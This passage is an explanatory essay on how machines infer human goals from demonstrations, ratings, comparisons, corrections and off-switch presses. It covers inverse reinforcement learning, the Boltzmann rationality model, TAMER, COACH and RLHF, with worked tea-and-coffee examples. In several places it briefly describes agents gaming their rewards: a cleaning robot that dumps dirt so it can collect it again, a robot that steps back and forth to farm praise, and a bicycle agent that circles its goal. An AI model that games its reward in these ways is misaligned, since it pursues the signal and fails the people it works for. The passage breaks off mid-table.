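# Inferring human goals from commands, feedback and demonstrations: what each method assumes about people

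## What it takes to infer a person's goal

Goal inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. It matters for any machine that acts on someone's behalf, because people find it hard to write down their goals in a form that a machine can pursue. In a classic example from *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018), a designer rewards a cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it collects, and the robot learns to dump the dirt and collect it again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer the goal from the person's behaviour, such as demonstrations, ratings, choices or commands. To find the goal that would explain this behaviour, an algorithm needs some assumption about how people's goals lead to what they do, and a bad assumption can produce the wrong goal even from good data.

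### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of this work takes its basic terms from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of making decisions step by step. For a household robot in a kitchen, a *state* is everything about the situation that bears on the next decision, including where the robot stands, whether the kettle is full and which cups are clean. An *action* is something the robot can do in a given state, such as filling the kettle. Each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. For example, a full tray sometimes tips when the robot carries it. A *reward function* gives a number to each state, action or outcome according to how well it serves the person's goal. A hot cup of tea on the table might get 1, an empty table 0 and a broken cup −5. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in each state.

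Rewards often come late, so an action also has a *value*, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards likely to follow, with later ones usually counting for a little less. Filling the kettle brings no reward by itself, but it has a high value for somebody who wants tea. Once a designer has a reward function, a computer can calculate a good policy for it or find one by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Goal inference does the reverse, working from behaviour to reward.

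People can give the robot evidence of their goals in several ways. A *demonstration* is a record of the person doing the task, such as making tea, or steering the robot's arm through the motions. *Evaluative feedback* is a rating, reward or punishment for what the robot has just done. In a *preference comparison*, the person picks the better of two options, such as two ways of laying the table. A *command* names an outcome or an action, either in words ("bring me some tea") or as a target such as a desired score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that people also reveal information without meaning to. Someone who switches a robot off in a panic reveals a good deal about what it was about to do, and a row of shoes by the front door is evidence that someone cares about tidy shoes.

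### Running a model of the person backwards

Commands, feedback and demonstrations are only evidence of a person's goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, just posted a letter and set off on her next errand, or simply been behaving erratically. Her movements fit all three explanations, so an observer who prefers one must be drawing on something besides the movements.

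Bayes' rule sets out what that something is:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal given the behaviour. The last term is the prior, the probability that the observer assigned to the goal before seeing the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. The middle term, the *human model*, is the probability that a person with this goal would behave in this way. It describes human psychology, and the algorithm's designer has to supply it.

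Baker and his colleagues call this calculation inverse planning. It starts with a model of how someone with a given goal would plan, then works backward from the person's actions to the goal. In their experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were heading. The model gave each step a small penalty until the figure reached its goal, so a detour counted as evidence against the goals it led away from. The results supported the view that human observers reason in roughly this way, though Baker and his colleagues limit the claim to their simplified mazes. Evidence that observers interpret others as near-rational planners also does not show that people actually plan that way.

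The inference produces a probability distribution over possible goals, which is worth keeping because the same behavior can fit several goals equally well. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states, in which an expert's policy makes equal sense whether the high reward is in any one of three states. A method that returned a single reward function would have to pick one of them more or less arbitrarily.

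### The Boltzmann rule

The simplest human model assumes that people make no mistakes. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes this idealised case for comparisons, in which the person always chooses the preferred option and chooses at random when indifferent. Because the model gives mistakes zero probability, a single accidental choice of the worse option permanently rules out the person's true goal.

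Most methods use a softer rule. A *Boltzmann-rational*, or noisily rational, person chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

P(option) = exp(beta × value of the option) / sum of exp(beta × value) over all the options

The *rationality coefficient*, beta, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 1, the person chooses it half the time when beta is 0, 73% of the time when beta is 1, 88% when it is 2, and over 99% when it is 5. A negative beta describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. At −2, they choose the better one only 12% of the time. These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Beta alone therefore does not measure how rational a person is.

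Papers write the rationality coefficient differently, which matters when comparing their results. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that some papers write it as alpha and others use its inverse, 1/beta, for which a large number means a *less* rational person. Many leave the coefficient out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

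Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by assuming that a person is content with "good enough" and makes choices that come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Many patterns of choice fit this description. The Boltzmann rule is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads the probabilities as evenly as the description allows. A wider margin gives a lower beta. This is a reasonable argument for using the rule when one knows nothing else about the person, but it is much weaker as evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues also warn that with a wrong human model, a robot may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

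The rule's other advantage is that it applies to many kinds of signal. For each signal, the designer specifies which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. For a demonstration, they are all the ways the person could have done the task. A rating compares what the robot did with what the person expected of it. The command "avoid the rug" stands for every route that keeps off the rug, and the person chose it over the other things they might have said. The designer can then use the same formula to treat each signal as evidence about the reward.

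How much a choice reveals about a person's goal depends on the options they had. In one illustration, a robot must cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two routes to the target and prefers the one that avoids the rug, that counts against rewards that favour walking on the rug. It doesn't show whether the person cares about the target, because both routes reach it. A demonstration of the same walk settles more, because the person could also have gone somewhere else. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the Boltzmann rule with a single beta for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

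### Tea or coffee

A small example shows how much the inferred goal depends on the robot's model of the person. A person wants either tea or coffee. The drink they want has value 1 and the other has value 0. Before seeing anything, the robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The person then reaches for the coffee.

Suppose first that the person is Boltzmann-rational with beta = 2. Somebody who wants coffee reaches for it with probability 0.88, and somebody who wants tea reaches for it by mistake with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule gives

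P(wants coffee | reaches for coffee) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

Now suppose that the person reaches for coffee out of habit 90% of the time, whatever they want that morning. Both likelihoods are then 0.9, so they cancel and the probability that the person wants coffee stays at 0.5. With beta = −2, the likelihoods swap and that probability drops to 0.12. The robot observes the same act in all three cases but reaches a different conclusion in each.

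| Human model | Reaches for coffee when wanting coffee | Reaches for coffee when wanting tea | Probability that coffee is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, beta = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Habit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Boltzmann, beta = −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The prior matters too. If the robot had started out 90% sure that this person was a tea drinker, the same reach under beta = 2 would have raised the probability of coffee from 0.10 to only 0.45. More evidence can overrule a prior, but it does not so easily correct a wrong human model, and more data of the same kind can push the conclusions of different models further apart. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and the person reaches for coffee five times, with the same wish throughout and each reach independent of the others. The probability of coffee rises above 0.9999 under beta = 2, falls below 0.0001 under beta = −2,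 and stays at 0.5 under habit.

Neither of the awkward models is far-fetched. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that habit is common. In one classic experiment, rats that had pressed a lever for food many times kept pressing it after the food had become associated with illness, while rats with less training stopped. People who had run the same route through a virtual maze nine times missed many of the new shortcuts. Observers make some allowance for habit, but too little. When Gershman and his co-authors asked 264 adults whether a commuter would take a newly opened shortcut, 94% expected it after watching two trips along the old route, and 86% still expected it after watching eight.

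A negative beta, which means a person tends to choose the worse option, can reflect a false belief. If someone has swapped the labels on the tea and coffee tins, a person who wants tea and chooses sensibly by the label will usually reach for coffee, with exactly the same probabilities as if beta were −2. The forum post *Data for IRL* describes a similar case, in which a person takes a longer road because they don't know about a shortcut. An algorithm that assumes they know about it infers that something along the longer road must be rewarding.

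Even with the right kind of model, the designer has to get beta about right. Assuming beta = 5 for our coffee drinker would have given a probability of 0.99 from that single reach. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner grows more confident as the assumed beta rises, whether or not the person's choices justify that confidence.

### Methods that output a reward and methods that output a policy

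A robot can also learn from people without inferring their goal. *Masked IRL* (2025) notes in passing that a designer can use human input to infer either a reward function or a policy, whatever the type of input. Demonstrations can be used for *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour (its maximum-entropy version builds on the Boltzmann rule), or for imitation learning, which trains a policy to do what the person did. Comparisons can also be used to train a reward function or to shape a policy directly.

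Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), describe learning a reward as separating *what* to achieve from *how* to achieve it. If the owner moves house, the old policy may send the robot to a cupboard that no longer exists, but the reward for a hot cup of tea still applies, and the robot can work out a new policy from it. Ramachandran and Amir make the same case, and call the reward function the most succinct and transferable description of a task. A learned reward also lets the robot do better than its teacher. However, a machine that optimises hard can turn a small error in the reward into a large error in behaviour. Imitation avoids much of that risk but keeps the robot near the human level, a limit Carroll calls both a blessing and a curse.

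A policy learner doesn't infer what the person wants, but it still relies on an assumption about the person. A robot trained to copy the coffee drinker's morning reach will serve coffee. That is the wanted drink with probability 0.88 if the person chooses with beta = 2, 0.5 if the reach was habit, and 0.12 if the labels are swapped. The robot contains no formula for human error, but whoever built it has assumed that what the person does is what the person would like done. Carroll states this assumption explicitly, saying that imitation learning treats human actions as examples of the behaviour we want. As a counterexample, he notes that nobody needs a robot that craves coffee in the morning because its teacher did.

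*Masked IRL* observes that earlier robot-learning methods that take language instructions assume those instructions are clear and unambiguous. A command like "Bring me the usual" doesn't fit that assumption unless the robot knows the person.

Carroll's survey, from December 2018, is an early attempt to compare many methods by the signal they train on, their assumptions about the human, their output and how well they scale. According to Carroll, IRL requires demonstrations that are close to optimal. Learning from preferences requires comparisons that are close to optimal, and clips long enough to show what matters. Imitation requires people who can do the task, which is a demanding condition for tasks such as controlling a robot with ten arms or running an economy. Even then, people may still be able to say which of two outcomes they prefer.

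Carroll concludes that most of the problems with these methods stem from their assumptions about people. He does not think anyone can drop such assumptions entirely, partly because of a result showing that a person's goals and errors cannot both be learned from behaviour alone. He suggests that designers look for methods that still work reasonably well when the assumptions fail. The survey reports no experiments, and its comparison is incomplete because it leaves out methods that train a policy on commands. But any such comparison should include its column "assumptions about the human", even for methods that seem to make none.

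## Inferring a reward from behaviour assumed to be nearly rational

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people act in close to the best way to get what they want. If that is true, a learner can search for the reward function that makes their behaviour most sensible.

The reasons to infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour are that a reward is compact, carries over to new situations and lets the machine outdo its teacher. Jeon and colleagues ran one experiment in grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, where the reward consisted of three numbers, one for each component of the colour. A policy for such a grid has to give an action for each of the 625 cells, and a new destination needs a new policy, whereas the three numbers still apply when the cells are rearranged.

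### Many rewards fit the same optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a demonstrator who always acts optimally. They worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that these rewards must meet. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. An action then matters only through the states it leads to, so the demonstrated action a* is optimal in state s if, for every other action a,

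Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of arriving in state s′ and following the demonstrated policy from there, and each sum runs over the possible next states. The condition requires the average value of the next state to be at least as high under the demonstrated action as under any other action.

Any constant reward, including zero, passes this test, because all states then have the same value and the two sides are equal. A robot could therefore watch someone make perfect tea a thousand times and still be unable to rule out that the person is indifferent to everything. There are also infinitely many rewards that favour tea, since multiplying one by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

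*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the usual remedy of adding a second objective. Maximum-margin methods, for example, pick the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest gap. This excludes the constant reward, but the preference for a wide gap comes from the designer and adds no evidence about the person.

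Ambiguity about the reward is sometimes harmless. Abbeel and Ng (2004) show in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm can perform almost as well as the expert, judged by the expert's reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes taken and cups broken, because two policies that on average take the same time and break the same number of cups are equally good whatever the weights.

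But the ambiguity does matter when the reward is applied to new situations, as it is supposed to be. If every route through a kitchen crosses the same rug, demonstrations in that kitchen can't show how much the person minds walking on it. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that when a second environment offers trade-offs between features that the first one lacks, even unlimited feedback in the first can leave several rewards possible, some of which feedback in the second would rule out.

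Their solution is to choose the teaching environments as carefully as the feedback. They generated 50 small grid worlds with the same reward and different layouts, and kept ten for testing. Rewards learned from well-chosen environments led to optimal behaviour in the test grids, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments did not. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the method needed only about four environments on average. The teacher in these tests was a flawless simulated expert who already knew the reward, so the results show what good teaching could achieve, not what ordinary users would do.

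### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Real demonstrations are often inconsistent. Suppose a robot has four recordings of someone's morning, three ending in coffee and one in tea. If the robot assumes that the person never makes mistakes and always wants the same thing, it must infer that they like both drinks equally, even though they chose coffee more often.

Brian Ziebart and three colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. It applies the Boltzmann rule to whole *trajectories*, meaning complete sequences of states and actions:

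P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has no beta because the scale of the reward absorbs it. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each state a weight, and takes the reward of a trajectory to be the sum of the weights of the states it visits.
2. It sets all the weights to zero, which makes every trajectory equally likely.
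3. It calculates how often the model would visit each state under the current weights.
4. It raises the weights of states that the demonstrator visited more often than the model does, and lowers the weights of states that the demonstrator visited less often.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the frequencies match.

Step 4 follows from maximising the probability of the demonstrations. If w is the list of weights and f_demo lists the demonstrator's average visits to each state, the average log-probability of a demonstration is w · f_demo − log Z. The slope of the first term is f_demo. The slope of log Z is the average number of visits under the model, because differentiating each exponential multiplies it by the visits in that trajectory. The gradient is therefore

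gradient = demonstrator's visit frequencies − model's visit frequencies

The log-probability has no false peaks, so a learner that keeps climbing in small steps approaches the best fit.

The coffee example needs only one weight, w, for ending in coffee, with tea fixed at 0. When w = 0, the model gives coffee a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A step of size 1 moves w to 0.25, which raises the probability of coffee to 0.56 and cuts the gradient to 0.19. The gradient reaches zero when exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1) = 0.75, which means exp(w) = 3 and the fitted difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10.

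The constant reward now explains the four recordings less well than the fitted one, giving them a joint probability of 0.06 compared with 0.11. The reward is still ambiguous, because adding the same amount to both drinks' rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference of 1.10 also assumes that beta is 1, and with beta = 2 it would be 0.55. If all four recordings had ended in coffee, the gradient would never reach zero and w would grow without limit, unless the designer capped it or supplied a prior.

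In the same example, a robot that copies the recorded frequencies will serve tea one morning in four, whereas a robot that uses IRL and maximises the fitted reward will always serve coffee. The second robot does better than the person did if the tea was a mistake, but worse if the person likes an occasional change, and the four recordings don't show which is true.

For longer tasks, Z covers far too many trajectories to list, so later methods estimate it by sampling or by approximating the reward near the demonstration. Another difficulty, which Ghosal and colleagues point out, is that people cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when their actions have uncertain results. If a tray tips by accident, a model that assumes the person chose the entire trajectory would treat the spill as part of the choice. Ghosal and colleagues instead model a demonstration as a series of choices between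 actions, each made in the state the person has reached.

### Corrections and off switches as choices

Jeon and colleagues call their extension of the Boltzmann rule to other signals *reward-rational implicit choice*, because people often choose without anyone having shown them a list of options:

P(c | r, C) = exp(beta × r(ψ(c))) / sum over every option c′ in C of exp(beta × r(ψ(c′)))

C is the set of options, c is the one the person chose and r is the reward function. The *grounding function*, ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function scores what the robot does and not a person's shove or button press. If an option could lead to several behaviours, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)).

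| Signal | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping where the robot is, or finishing the planned path |

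The comparison row yields the formula that developers also use to train language models on people's preferences.

With this formula, a robot can calculate how much to learn from whether its owner presses the off switch. Suppose that standing still is worth 0 to the owner, and that the robot's planned path is worth −5 if it breaks a cup and 1 otherwise. The robot gives each case a probability of 0.5, and beta is 1. The owner would press the switch with probability 0.99 in the bad case and 0.27 in the good one, so a press raises the probability of the bad case to 0.79, while no press lowers it to below 0.01. Not pressing is therefore stronger evidence than pressing, but only if the owner was watching and could reach the switch.

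To combine signals, the learner multiplies their probabilities, and each signal can have its own beta. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A designer first writes a reward that works in two layouts. The learner treats this as a choice among rewards the designer might have written. Many other rewards would have produced the same motions in those layouts, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table in new ones. After the learner also received one improved path and one comparison, all the remaining rewards produced the right motion in all four layouts. Jeon and colleagues assumed the feedback contained no errors.

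### From "good enough" to the Boltzmann rule

The argument that derives the Boltzmann rule from "good enough" choices starts with *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for any option above some threshold. Jeon and colleagues replace the threshold with the assumption that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average.

Write p(c) for the probability of option c and r(c) for its reward. The task is to maximise the entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), while keeping Σ p(c) equal to 1 and Σ p(c) r(c) equal to the best reward minus ε. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives

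log p(c) = beta × r(c) + constant

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the Boltzmann rule. Beta is the multiplier that holds the average reward at the required level, so each shortfall corresponds to one beta. Beta grows without limit as the shortfall approaches zero, equals 0 when the shortfall matches that of random choice, and is negative for any larger shortfall.

The entropy step matters as soon as there are more than two options. Suppose that tea is worth 1 to someone, coffee 0.5 and water 0, and that their choices earn 0.75 on average. They could pick tea and coffee half the time each, or tea three-quarters of the time and water the rest. The Boltzmann rule instead predicts 61.6% tea, 26.8% coffee and 11.6% water, with a beta of about 1.67. Replacing Simon's threshold with an average therefore changes the theory, because a satisficer in his sense who regards 0.5 as good enough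 would never pick water.

### Fitting beta to each kind of feedback

A person may answer comparisons reliably but steer a robot clumsily. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting a separate beta to each kind of feedback works better than using a default of 1. They first gave the person a known reward to pursue and found the beta that best explained the resulting feedback. They then used that beta to infer rewards the learner did not know.

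Their simulations used a 10 by 10 grid with four colours of tile. The learner fitted beta using five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then inferred a new reward from five more pieces. The researchers measured *regret*, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than chance. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted beta worked about as well as the true one. The default beta did much worse when people were noisier than it implied, but hardly worse when they were more reliable.

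This asymmetry arises because a high assumed beta makes the inference overconfident. If someone who wants tea reaches for coffee by accident, the model gives that slip a probability of 0.27 with beta = 1 but only 0.007 with beta = 5, so at the higher value a single slip almost rules out the true goal. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low beta when in doubt. In their simulations, a low guess made the reward estimates less accurate but had little effect on the robot's behaviour.

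They also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They fitted beta on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 tests. They deliberately made demonstrating hard: the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing, whereas people could take as long as they liked over a comparison. Fitting beta improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest improvement came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because a wrong beta also leads it to request the wrong kind. Seven people is a small sample, and an easier way to demonstrate might have reduced the benefit.

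Jeon and colleagues had earlier found it best to begin with demonstrations and use comparisons later for fine-tuning, but their simulated people made no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative when people are very reliable, and comparisons when they are noisy, even if beta is the same for both. A noisy person choosing among thousands of possible trajectories will often produce one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two that differ in something important.

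A fitted beta can compensate for some systematic biases. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly influenced by the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with a fitted beta and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. But fitting beta did not help for those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The calibration also assumes that people pursue an assigned goal about as carefully as their own.

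### When a person steps in

A correction carries information in its timing as well as its direction. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it placed blocks in coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong place, and people could grab it at any time to correct it. The recordings contain 3,585 corrections.

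The researchers trained a neural network to predict when someone would step in, given the robot's path and a possible goal. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to goals that would have made the person likely to step in when they did. Apart from this timing, the robot has only two pieces of information at the start of a correction: where the person grabbed it and which way they began to push. Adding the timing improved the robot's estimate of the goal for corrections in the first 90% of the path, but made it worse when the researchers also included later corrections. Timing did not help at the end of a correction, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

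The network used seven features of the robot's motion and predicted corrections better than a version that used only a Boltzmann-style measure of efficiency. People therefore seem to respond to more than efficiency. The result is weaker evidence against the Boltzmann rule itself, because a designer could keep the rule and add other features to the reward.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a follow-up with Fitzgerald, Wang (2026) converts 876 corrections from the same 120 people into comparisons. The corrected path counts as better than the path the robot had planned. Before the correction, each moment counts as worse than the one before it, on the theory that people watch the robot's behaviour get worse until they decide to act. Using both kinds of comparison gave the lowest error in inferring the goal, but not significantly lower than the best version of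 either kind alone. The method worked about as well for people outside the training data. Wang did not test whether a robot that acts on the learned values would need fewer corrections.

The timing of an intervention also depends on what people think of the robot. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. A learner that ignores this could mistake high expectations of the robot for a strong preference about the task.

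### What the inference assumes

For the inferred reward to be right, all of the following need to hold, at least approximately:

- The designer knows which options the person had. With the wrong set, the learner can mistake the only available choice for a preferred one.
- The learner knows the dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, and so does the person. A traveller who doesn't know about a shortcut breaks this assumption.
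- The features cover everything the person cares about. A reward that depends only on the colours of the tiles cannot represent a dislike of noise, so the learner will attribute the person's detours to colour.
- The goal stays the same throughout. Multiplying the probabilities treats every piece of feedback as evidence about one reward, even if the person wants coffee on weekdays and tea on Sundays. Language-conditioned IRL relaxes this by letting the reward depend on a command.
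- The person's errors are random, and costly ones are rarer than cheap ones. Swapped labels on the tea and coffee tins break this assumption, because they push the mistakes in one direction.

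## Learning from a person's ratings, rewards and comparisons

Demonstrations help only if somebody can do the task, but people can often judge how well a task is done even when they can't do it themselves. For example, dog trainers can't smell explosives, but they teach dogs to find them with little more than praise and treats. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, take working animals as evidence that very simple signals can teach complex behaviour.

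The learner still has to interpret the judgement. "Good" might mean that its last action was pleasant in itself, that the action will lead to good results later, or that it was better than the learner's usual performance. Algorithms that learn from ratings differ mainly in which of these meanings they assume.

### Adding up praise

The simplest option is to treat each rating as an ordinary reward and look for the behaviour with the largest total. Suppose a robot has to carry tea to a table three steps away while its owner rates each action. Each step towards the table earns +1, each step back earns −0.5, and putting the cup down on the table earns +2 and ends the task. A robot that goes straight to the table collects 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back collects 0.5 for each pair of steps, so after forty steps it has 10 without having delivered the tea.

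Discounting doesn't reliably prevent this. If each reward counts for 1% less with every step of delay, circling is worth about 25 and delivering the tea 4.9. The robot delivers the tea only if the discount is steep. At 20% per step, circling is worth 1.7 and delivery 3.5.

The problem arises because the +1 for a forward step outweighs the −0.5 for a backward one. If the owner scolded backward steps as strongly as they praised forward ones, the loop would add up to zero. But an owner who says "good" to encourage progress has no reason to balance praise and scolding this way. An owner who is watching would soon stop praising a robot that keeps stepping back and forth. The greater danger is a learner that has built a reward function from earlier comments and keeps optimising it after the owner has left the room.

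*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case from 1998 in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal at varying distances. Engineers wrote that reward by hand, but human trainers can cause the same problem. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues of people teaching with rewards and punishments. According to their summary, people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available, rather than how much immediate reward it brought. A learner that treated this feedback as immediate reward could end up with a reward function that made it stay in places of no real value. Ho and three co-authors stated their conclusion in the title of a 2019 paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication,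 not reinforcements*.

### Judging an action by what it leads to

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the loop because it never adds up ratings. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it learns to predict the rating for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The tea robot would predict +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it would go forward every time.

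TAMER considers only the next rating when choosing an action, so that rating has to reflect everything the action will lead to. In effect, the algorithm treats the rating as the action's long-run value, assuming that the learner behaves perfectly afterwards. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so if the learner makes several decisions a second, TAMER spreads each rating over recent actions.

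This interpretation assumes that people rate an action the same way regardless of how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having online participants train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the long way round.

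Everyone therefore saw the same first step in that round, and only the dog's history differed. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating for this step was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The ratings for bad dogs differed significantly from those for each of the other two groups. On average, people praised a mediocre step when the dog had been doing worse before, and criticised it otherwise.

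### Judging an action against the learner's habits

The same researchers designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback of this kind. It treats a rating as the action's *advantage*:

advantage = value of taking this action now − value of following the present policy

Both values assume that the learner follows its present policy afterwards. Suppose that dropping a cup is worth 0 in the long run, carrying it slowly 6 and carrying it briskly 10. The rating for each action then depends on what the robot usually does:

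| Action | Long-run value | Advantage if the robot nearly always drops cups | Advantage if it nearly always carries them briskly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the cup | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Carry it slowly | 6 | +6 | −4 |
| Carry it briskly | 10 | +10 | 0 |

At first the trainer praises the learner for carrying the cup slowly, but later criticizes it for the same behavior, as animal trainers often do. The trainer also praises a good habit less as it takes hold, and can eventually stop commenting.

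COACH doesn't build a reward function. After each rating, it changes the numbers that define its policy by

step size × rating × (direction that makes the action likelier) / (probability of the action)

Praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing each update by the action's probability keeps common actions from becoming more likely merely because the robot tries them more often. If the ratings are advantages, this procedure converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. To give such ratings, the trainer has to estimate the robot's current policy by watching it.

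In a test on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, a trainer used COACH to teach five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also forgot behaviour it had already learned. In one scenario, the trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay still near the ball, but when the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still, whereas under COACH any praise strengthens the action.

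These tests are informal, and the trainer was one of COACH's inventors. The dog study also only partly supports the advantage model. The model predicts a rating of about 0 for a dog that repeats its usual detour, and the lowest rating for a dog that has slipped from the best path. The repeating dog instead had the lowest average, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback expresses rewards, advantages or the desired policy. The paper proposes a variant, E-COACH, and proves that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

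### From choices to a reward function

A comparison spares people the trouble of choosing a number. The usual model of comparisons takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two options, the Bradley-Terry formula is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with beta set to 1. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised its use for training neural networks in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes the approach:

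1. People watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair.
2. A neural network assigns a reward to every action in every state, and a clip's score is the sum of the rewards in it.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the people's choices as probable as possible under the formula.
4. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that earns a high total of the learned reward.

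Suppose the network gives clip A a score of 3 and clip B a score of 2. The formula predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.73. If someone chooses B, training raises the rewards along B and lowers those along A, with a strength of 0.73. If they choose A, training does the opposite with a strength of only 0.27, because the formula already gave that choice the higher probability.

Developers call this family of methods *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and it is best known for training language models.

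### Partial return and regret

Step 2 assumes that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Van Roy gives the example of a robot in a grid with treasure in the far corner and no reward anywhere else. Under this assumption, if the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, a person has no preference between one in which it walks towards the treasure and one in which it walks away, though real people would presumably choose the first.

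Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead judge clips by *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have certain results,

regret = best total available at the start − (rewards in the clip + best total available at the end)

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues use a delivery game in which a van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination and can collect each coin only once. In clip A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and finds no coins.

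| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
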